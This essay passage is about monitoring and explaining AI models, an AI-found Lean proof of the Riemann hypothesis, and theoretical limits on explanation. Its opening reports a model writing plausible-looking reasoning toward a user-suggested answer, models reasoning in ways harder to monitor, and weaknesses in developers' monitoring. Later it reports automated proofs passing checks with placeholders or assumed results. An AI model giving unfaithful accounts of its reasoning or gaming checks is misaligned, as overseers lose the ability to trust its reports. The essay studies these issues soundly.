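Developers release these models without an account of how they work. Instead, they test a model before release, train classifiers to catch harmful requests and answers, and monitor it in use. They also read its written reasoning. Most leading models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another program can check these steps for signs of trouble.

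Written reasoning is useful evidence but can be misleading. In one of Anthropic's traces, the model started from a number the user had suggested and wrote a calculation that would arrive at it, with steps that looked like ordinary working. Lindsey expects written reasoning to become a less reliable check as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one reason Anthropic's team wants to monitor internal activity directly, even with tools that explain only some of it.

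Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR assessed this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), and its best guess was that the claim was right. It thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

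METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Mowshowitz (2026) takes up METR's questions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and thinks that a verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard the safety problem is. The company's faults look fixable if safety mostly requires care and good operations, but if it requires more, the outlook is grim for every developer. METR's reason for reassurance is temporary. In November 2026, METR estimated that the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

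## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Language models also write mathematical proofs, which people can check far more rigorously than testing or monitoring allows. A simple program can confirm that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In November 2026, this kind of check established the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, before anyone could explain why it was true.

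Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 while studying the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians can extend it to every complex number except 1. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it marks a point on a plane.) The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis states that these other points all have real part exactly 1/2. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula gives about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error at a million can't exceed about 550, and it sets similar limits for larger numbers.

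### How Lean checks a proof

A proof in a journal leaves out steps that expert readers can fill in, while a formal proof includes every step so that a computer can check it against the basic rules of logic. The mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular software for this among mathematicians.

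Lean treats a proof as an object that a program can take as input, just as it can take a number. To prove that 6 is even, a person supplies the number 3, and Lean computes that 3 + 3 is 6. A proof that the square of every even number is even works like a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is even, and returns a proof that its square is even. Given 6 and the proof that 6 is even, it returns a proof that 36 is even. If someone supplies 6 with a proof that 8 is even, Lean rejects the step because the proof is about a different number.

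A small program called the kernel makes these comparisons. It checks only that each object is a proof of exactly what the next step requires, not whether the step is sensible or useful. People therefore need to trust the kernel and the statement of the theorem, but not whoever wrote the proof.

Writers can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Until recently, translating a long proof into a language like Lean took years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own results.

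### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines long, and Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The same code proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 3 and how many in 7.

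Alpöge published no readable version of the proof. He had produced a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he considered it unfit to post. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2.

Alpöge says he chose the direction and Claude did much of the later work. He had seen two ideas combine well in a simpler setting, and he guided the search toward a comparable setting for the Riemann hypothesis itself. His model was Sergei Stepanov's proof of an easier version of the hypothesis, with functions in place of whole numbers. Stepanov used functions that vanish several times over at the same point, as x³ does at zero. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing.

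Claude suggested building a substitute from a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link would imitate one more repeated zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge picked this suggestion from dozens as the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had little mastery of one of the main fields the proof uses. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he paraphrased a summary and warned that it might make no sense. This account of who did what is based on his recollection and on a timeline that Claude compiled, which begins on 6 October. If it is correct, even the person who directed the work could not fully explain why the proof succeeds.

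### Four questions about a checked proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote a Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The questions soon became the checklist for Alpöge's proof.

Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the theorem people have in mind. His example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove that version, but a mistake that made a statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof could pass every later check. Some statements are also very long. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, takes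 more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib, and experts had examined its wording, before Alpöge's proof existed. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the one-line statement that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor of the form −2(*n* + 1), then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The "+ 1" is there because Lean counts from 0, and without it the statement would wrongly include 0 among the known zeros.

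The next step is to check that the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error. This can be hard to do. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores to finish. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all 175,187 files without errors. Dozens of other people soon did the same.

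The code must also prove the right statement, not a similar one with altered definitions or hidden assumptions. This is a danger with AI-written proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and several groups tried to put the argument into Lean. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes one automated attempt that filled gaps with placeholders, which Lean accepted although they proved nothing. Another team completed its version by assuming the two deepest results it needed.

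To rule this out for the Riemann proof, Lean users wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement and compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's code. Two independent tools found an exact match. Sutherland also listed everything the proof assumes and found only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is that statements that imply each other count as equal.

Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Such bugs exist, and Lean's developers had dealt with one that summer. An AI that trains by trying to pass checks might find another. The remedy is to export the finished proof as plain data, which can't run code, and check it with kernels that different people have written in different programming languages. The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes. A kernel called nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, using 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, accepted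 it in just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, checked the compiled files one by one. Five of them exceeded its step limit, but passed once Sutherland raised it.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof had passed all four tests. According to the statement, con-leche and one other checker come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. It matters that others repeated Sutherland's checks independently, because he had run them with the help of Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same family of models that found the proof.

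The computer check is the strongest substitute for understanding among the cases so far. Nobody has to know how Claude arrived at a step, because the check tests only the finished proof. KataGo's record left open the possibility that it would fail in some rare position, but a proof about all the zeros rules out any exception. Verifying a chess endgame table similarly proves its moves correct without explaining them.

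### A shorter proof and the first explanations

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a much shorter proof of the same theorems. They published a compact edition and a longer one meant for reading. The table shows how long a person would take to read each version at one line a minute, eight hours every day.

| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time |
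|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 97 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 21 months |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 5 months |

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checks of both the original and the compact edition at the University of Waterloo. Six kernels accepted the compact edition on 26 November in a five-hour run. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so most of the original's 17 million lines were not essential. But the edition for readers is four times as long as the compact one, which suggests that the shortest proof is not the easiest to understand.

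Outsiders had begun to map the argument within a day. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and three main stages. The first stage uses advanced number theory to show that, over stretches of numbers as far out as one likes, a certain sum over the primes stays below a limit that grows only slightly faster than √x. The second stage shows that a zero of the zeta function with a real part above 1/2 would break this limit. A zero with a real part of 0.8, for example, would add a wave to the sum whose height grows like x^0.8 and eventually exceeds the limit. The last stage uses a symmetry of the zeta function. Every zero to the left of the line at 1/2 has a mirror image to the right, so ruling out zeros on the right also rules them out on the left.

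This outline is short enough to hold in mind, and mathematicians already understood the last two stages well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which establishes the ceiling. Rubinstein drafted a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. The second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. The Lean code proves what is needed, but readers can't yet learn from the guide why it is true.

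By early December, people had a map of the proof and explanations of its easier parts. But McBurnett (2026) wrote in *After the heroes* on 30 November that no human had read through the original code, and quoted Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians were interested in the proof, and hundreds of them crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

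The argument may well become shorter still, as Alpöge expects, and there are precedents. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini needed 500 pages for a nearly complete proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six.

### Earlier proofs that nobody could survey

Mathematicians have argued about such proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Appel and Haken showed that any counterexample would contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent over a thousand hours confirming that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample, which was too much work for a person to repeat by hand.

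The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that it is right. To accept the four-colour proof, mathematicians had to trust that a machine had worked properly. Tymoczko compared this to trusting the result of an experiment, and concluded that mathematical knowledge could now depend on experience.

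Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is only a way of finding out whether something is a proof, so finding a better way doesn't change the nature of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that this kind of trust was nothing new, because anyone who does a long calculation on paper trusts that they haven't made a mistake.

Later events mostly support Teller about certainty. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem that covered both the human reasoning and the cases checked by computer, so people no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's programs. Human checking has limits too. Referees spent years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and finally said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to check the proof formally, which took about 20 years of human work.

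Teller's reply doesn't address the other reason people survey a proof, which is to see why the theorem is true. Suppose a person with unlimited time worked through all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof on paper. She would gain more than from tracing a language model by hand, because each line is a valid reason for a later one. By the end she would know that the hypothesis is true without having to trust Lean or Alpöge. But she might still be unable to say which few ideas make the argument work, just as a child can multiply 47 by 36 correctly without knowing why a zero goes at the end of the second row.

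Some computer proofs may offer little more than their individual steps. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour those numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits, so the team's programs had to rule out enormous groups of colourings at once. The proof filled 200 terabytes.

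That proof gives no hint of what is special about 7,825. The Riemann proof looks more likely to be understood, since it has a plan with recognisable stages and has already become far shorter. Its original length was therefore a poor guide to how much of it people will eventually be able to understand.

Long human proofs also complicate Tymoczko's picture. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and probably nobody understands all of them. One reader of a mathematics blog cited it as a precedent for accepting Alpöge's proof. But for each part of the classification, some mathematician understood the argument well enough to write it down, while nobody understood some parts of the Riemann proof that well when Alpöge released it.

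### Readable and unreadable results

Whether people can read an AI-assisted proof depends on more than the kind of machine that helped find it. On 20 November, Alpöge and his collaborators released three major results that relied heavily on AI. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao listed them by how "digested" they were.

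The most digested result concerns the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote a readable proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and also checked it in Lean. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved something similar for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Their proof uses a computer to build an approximate solution and then shows that an exact one exists nearby. Tao calls that paper "technically human-readable" and its strategy broadly clear, but thinks it still needs proper writing. The Riemann proof was the least digested because it existed only in Lean.

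Part of the difference may come from the problems themselves. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a route that experts already expected to work, whereas the Riemann proof appears to draw on much of modern number theory. People had also put more effort into writing up the Euler result. The list does show that language models can help produce a proof that people understand on the day it appears, but given these differences, it doesn't show how readable each proof could become.

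A result can also be very easy to check even if a person would have been unlikely to find it. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that move points using only addition and multiplication, such as the rule that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks space near each point. For this rule it is 1 everywhere, and the rule that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule can be undone by a rule that also uses only addition and multiplication.

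By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check the counterexample, a person computes the determinant and then shows that no rule can undo the original one, for instance by finding two points that it sends to the same place. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Verifying it requires no special checker or 17 million lines of code, and nobody has to know how the model came up with the formulas. But this check shows only that the conjecture fails, so mathematicians still had reason to ask why.

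### What an answer is worth without an explanation

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that a certified answer to a mathematical problem is not yet a solution. In *After Math* (2026), about OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, they distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones. A machine can check a logical proof without understanding it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. Mathematicians used to produce the two together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first having some of the ideas.

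In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that an ordinary proof lets mathematicians believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves. This proof has 17 million lines, so they have to rely on software and on the people who ran it. The objection is weaker than it looks, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, and a mathematician who cites a theorem from an unfamiliar field already relies on other people.

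Their point about ideas is stronger, but "empty" goes too far. Mathematicians have spent decades proving results that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version. One example is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976. A later version repeats a short calculation with trial values up to 2(ln *n*)², or about 106,000 for a 100-digit *n*, and the generalised hypothesis guarantees that this is enough. Other tests have had such a guarantee without the hypothesis since 2002, so the practical gain is small. Still, the proof made a conditional result certain, and it would have done so even if nobody ever understood it.

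A certificate is much less useful to someone who wants to extend the result. The Lean theorem covers the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, but not the many other functions that have their own Riemann hypotheses. To adapt the argument to those, a person has to know which steps depend on special properties of the functions it already covers. A machine might be able to adapt it without human help, just as Claude shortened the proof without help, but people would then have another result without an explanation.

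Park warns that if universities stop training mathematicians because machines can prove theorems, fewer people will be able to make sense of what the machines produce. He writes that "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." His example is the small network that learned to add by using waves, which researchers could decode only because they had the training to recognise those waves.

Others would change what mathematicians get credit for. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, writes that proofs have always been a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding. He proposes that a compelling new explanation should earn the kind of recognition that a new proof used to. Tao made a related case in a public lecture that summer, quoted by McBurnett, for putting less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting it, until a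 result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Current incentives may work against this. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow.

Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown it away. He argues that having a proof is now separate from understanding it. He compares Alpöge to someone taking a book off a shelf in an endless library, although he later agreed with a critic that this makes the achievement sound too passive. Persiflage writes that "the work on RH can begin" now that everyone can try to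 read the book.

Persiflage has the better argument about releasing the proof. Within days of publication, other people had confirmed the proof, shortened it and started to explain it. They could not have done so if Alpöge had waited until he understood everything. Conrad's complaint would be stronger if Alpöge had claimed to understand the proof or had asked others to accept it unchecked.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the proof's ideas will take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Like Tao, he treats the certificate and the explanation as separate achievements, and he thinks mathematicians won't be satisfied until they have both.

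On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI and also claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Persiflage doubts the draft but is also wary of those reports, because AI models often make easily fixed errors sound serious. Readers could follow Masullo's reasoning from the first day but couldn't tell whether it was right, which was the reverse of their position with Alpöge's code.

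### Matching an explanation to the proof

Publishing a readable paper for the ideas and a Lean proof for the certainty may not be enough, because the two proofs can differ. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026), whose findings Torres summarises, examines such a pair. When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may replace an argument that doesn't work with a different one that does. Lean's acceptance of the new argument may then be no evidence for the original. The team found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof.

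Both versions can still lead to the same true theorem, so the mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the result. But it matters to readers who want to learn from the paper why the theorem holds, because they may be studying an argument that nobody has checked. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 had a similar fault. The model gave the right answer but described a method it had not used.

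Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it came without a written proof, but any explanation that people now write could introduce it. Readers can't assume, for example, that the Lean certificate covers the wording of Rubinstein's guide. One safeguard is to check the explanation in pieces. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* links each step of its account to the Lean code behind it, and reports a separate Lean check that the hypothesis follows from the ceiling on the sum over primes. That part of the explanation now has its own certificate, but the account of where the ceiling comes from still depends on people reading the code correctly.

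## Whether a human-sized explanation must exist

Mathematicians are looking for a short explanation of why the Riemann proof works, and interpretability researchers are looking for a short explanation of how language models work. Several writers have argued that no such explanation exists for the most capable machines. The simplest case for this view is a counting argument.

### More rules than pages

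Suppose a lender asks each applicant 20 yes-or-no questions and then accepts or refuses them. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. The lender's rule needs a decision for each set, so listing the decisions takes 1,048,576 bits (digits that are 0 or 1). Each different list is a different rule, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible rules.

A page of 3,000 characters holds 24,000 bits, at eight bits per character, so there are 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible pages. Even if each page described a different rule, together they would cover only one rule in 2¹⁰²⁴⁵⁷⁶, a number with more than 308,000 digits. Nearly all rules therefore have no one-page description. The lender's complete list would fit in a 44-page booklet, but with ten more questions it would fill about 45,000 pages.

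Accepting mistakes barely helps. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, imagines choosing a rule by tossing a coin for every input, and calculates how well any short description could match it. The same method applied to the lender shows that for nearly every rule, no page gets more than 59% of the decisions right, when guessing gets 50%. (Rao states the theorem for descriptions almost as long as the full list, but the proof works only up to about 18% of that length.)

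Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a similar argument to infer that some decisions of a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than people, could have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The argument encodes each decision, along with the data and program behind it, as a whole number, and no method can shorten every whole number without losing information. This shows that some numbers can't be shortened, but not that any real machine's decision is one of them.

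### Whether the world is like a random rule

A typical rule for the lender looks like the record of a million coin tosses. Nobody could learn it from examples, because the decisions on half the applications would give no clue about the other half. Learning machines often do well on cases they have not seen, so the rules they learn can't be typical.

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) argue that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must have regularities in common. They base this on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that one learning method beats another only if its guesses suit the world. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun told James Manyika of Google that by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random and only a tiny number of things count as simple.

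The adding network's task has a short description. A list of the answers to all 12,769 sums takes about 87,000 bits, or more than three pages, but the rule "add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" fits on one line.

A rule that a machine can learn may be far too long to fit on a page. A trained network's file is a description of its rule, and is much shorter than a list of answers to every possible prompt. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 16 billion bits. They estimate that a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, the file would take about four years to read, and a one-page account would have to be over 600,000 times shorter than the file. Successful training shows that a description the size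 of the file exists, but it doesn't show whether a much shorter one does.

### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao's main result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, applies to every machine, not just to random rules. Rao treats a machine as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function that approximates it. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. According to the theorem, any explanation significantly simpler than the machine must give a different output for at least one input.

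If the explanation matched the machine on every input, the two would compute the same function, so the short program for the explanation would also produce the machine's outputs. The machine would then be no more complex than its explanation.

The theorem guarantees at least one mismatch, but a single mismatch may not matter. Suppose a page of rules agrees with the lender's algorithm on all but 100 of the 1,048,576 possible applications. Listing the 100 exceptions at 20 bits each takes 2,000 bits, about a twelfth of a page, and makes the description perfect.

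A machine's outputs may also be far simpler than the machine. The adding network has over 200,000 parameters, but if it gets every sum right, one line describes all its answers. By Rao's definition, that line is a perfect explanation, although it leaves out the waves. The Clock and the Pizza would count as explanations of each other because they give the same answers. The theorem is therefore about predicting a machine's answers and has little bearing on explaining how it finds them.

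Rao also examines machines whose outputs change only gradually as their inputs change. One way to describe such a machine is to divide the range of each input into ten steps and record one output for every combination. Two inputs need 100 entries, but a hundred inputs need 10¹⁰⁰. This method works for every function of this kind, but particular functions can be much easier to describe. For example, the average of a hundred inputs also changes gradually, and the word "average" is enough to describe it. Rao adds that an explanation can be much simpler if it needs to be accurate only in one region, such as applications similar to a particular customer's.

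### A conflict between four aims

Suzuki and Wang prove that if a task is complex enough and a machine does it well, no explanation of the machine can be both completely faithful and understandable to people. Their result also covers machines that produce text or images.

They call an explanation "completely faithful" only if a fixed program can read it and work out, to any precision, the probability that the machine gives each possible output. They have no mathematical definition of "understandable", so they use shortness instead, since people can't understand an explanation that is too long to read. The complexity of a task is the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into the right output. The machine's error depends on the probability it gives to the right output: 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8.

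Apart from some smaller terms, their result is

error + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right output

with everything measured in bits and averaged over the task.

Suppose someone asks a model to recite a telephone directory that cannot be compressed below a million bits. If the model assigns 100% probability to every correct digit, its error is zero. A faithful explanation of the model must then contain about a million bits, or 42 pages, because a program could use the explanation to print the directory. If the model's error is 200,000 bits, the explanation could be as short as 800,000 bits.

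This limit is weaker than it sounds. A program can always produce an output by containing a copy of it, so an output's complexity is never much greater than its length. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output. It allows a very short explanation of a yes-or-no loan decision, and a one-page explanation of a model that writes one-page replies.

In the directory example, the names and numbers make the explanation long. An engineer could understand how the model stores and finds them without knowing any of the entries. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, the engineer's account would not qualify, because nobody could use it to reproduce the directory.

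Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should stop seeking complete faithfulness and instead explain the parts that matter for a particular use. They also want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. The advice is reasonable, but the theorem sets no limit on how good a partial explanation can be, and they leave that problem for future work.

### Why powerful predictors must be complex

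In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a simple program could learn to predict a very wide range of sequences. In Legg's setting, one program writes an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and another, the predictor, is given the digits so far and guesses the next. The predictor has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be roughly that complex itself. For example, to learn every sequence that a 10,000-bit program can write, a predictor must be roughly 10,000 bits long.

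For any predictor, the proof constructs an infinite sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every digit. Each digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so if the first guess is 0, the sequence starts with 1. A program can write this sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself.

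Such sequences may never matter in practice. Legg also showed that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit a program can reach in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After 20 digits, this predictor tries about 2 million programs for about 2 million steps each, and after 50 digits it would need far more computation than any practical computer can do. The sequences that need a complex predictor are even slower to compute. A useful predictor may have to be complex to be fast, but Legg's theorem doesn't address that.

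A predictor can be both complex in Legg's sense and easy to explain. Legg describes one that learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits, waits until enough of them have produced the digits it needs, and predicts the next digit using one that agrees with the sequence so far. Its only complicated part is a number about *n* bits long, which records how many of those programs go on writing forever. When *n* is large, the predictor is very complex, but its method can still be explained in a paragraph.

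Legg's last theorem shows that any consistent and sufficiently rich system of mathematical axioms has a complexity threshold, probably around 1,000 bits. For any level above it, the axioms can't prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that level. Such predictors exist, but mathematicians could not prove that a given one works, so Legg expected work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental. The theorem only limits proofs of success at this extremely broad task. It doesn't stop people from explaining how a weather model or a language model works, because nobody claims that either can learn every sequence of that kind.

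### Computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do faster than by running them. Salamon and colleagues connect this to a 1967 theorem by Manuel Blum that limits how far any general procedure can speed up other computations. They take these ideas to suggest that no finite intelligence can gain predictive insight into every possible system.

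One of Wolfram's examples is a row of black and white cells that changes step by step. To find a cell's next colour, a person asks whether its left neighbour is black, and whether the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. If exactly one answer is yes, the cell turns black; otherwise it turns white. Starting from a single black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, and continues with no obvious pattern. Wolfram suspects that there is no shortcut for finding its colour after a million steps.

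He has extended this idea to machine learning. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, summarises the argument that a machine that had to be understandable could not use the power of irreducible processes.

The row of cells shows a gap in this argument. A short rule explains every change in the row, so people who know the rule understand the method and lack only a faster way to the result. There may be no explanation of why the middle cell is black after a million steps except the steps themselves, and the same may be true of the longest wins in an endgame table.

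Systems with irreducible details can also follow simple laws. Nobody can follow all the molecules in a bicycle pump, but halving the volume of the air at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. LeCun uses this law as an example of a description that predicts well while ignoring almost everything about the molecules. He also mentions systems for which people have no such simple law, including piles of sand and a material made of two sheets of carbon, which becomes a superconductor when one sheet is turned by 1.1 degrees.

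Only experiments can show how much of a trained network's computation is irreducible. Tigges's team removed most of the activations in part of a language model with little loss of accuracy, so at least some of that computation was unnecessary.

### The expert-system argument

Cheng argues that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that nobody can fully explain. The argument begins with expert systems, the leading type of AI in the 1980s. Programmers built these systems by interviewing specialists, such as doctors, and turning their answers into rules like "if the patient has these symptoms, then consider this disease".

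According to Cheng, a full explanation of a language model would be a set of readable rules that described its behaviour on every input, and such a set is equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems have proved much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no set of readable rules can match a language model, and that whatever the model does better than an expert system cannot be put into rules.

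The history of expert systems can't support this conclusion, because it shows only that the rules people wrote after interviewing specialists were too weak, not that all possible rules are. Yampolskiy points out that anyone could in principle convert a neural network into a huge tree of "if" statements. If that tree counts as an expert system, an expert system can do everything the network does. If it doesn't because it is too long to understand, Cheng needs to show that no shorter set of rules would work, which is the point in dispute.

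Two small cases are also counterexamples. Nobody wrote the adding network's method, but researchers can now explain most of it, and the network adds as well as before. Researchers have traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and those steps are still useful.

Cheng also argues that language and logic consist of separate concepts, while the quantities in a network all affect one another continuously. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*, whose every cut depends on interdependent things such as the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the force he applies. But people can describe mutual, continuous influence with equations. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line and covers the Sun and planets all pulling on each other at once.

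The failure of expert systems is still evidence of how hard it is to write down what experts know. Programmers spent years trying and succeeded only in narrow fields, so interviewing people is probably a poor way to find rules that could match a language model. Interpretability researchers can examine and alter a machine that already does the task, which those programmers could not do.

### Long, approximate and simpler models

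These formal results concern the total length of an explanation, but people often use descriptions that are too long to remember. A reader can look up copper in an encyclopedia and understand the article without reading the rest. Engineers can understand a processor in a similar way, by studying its adders separately from its memory.

Understanding a machine one part at a time works only if the parts are fairly independent. If a machine has 1,000 parts and each interacts with five others, there are 2,500 interactions to understand. If every part interacts with every other, there are 499,500. Climate models are sometimes closer to the second case, which is why scientists struggle to trace an error to one component. Ordinary training doesn't require a network's parts to be independent, so researchers have to find out whether they are.

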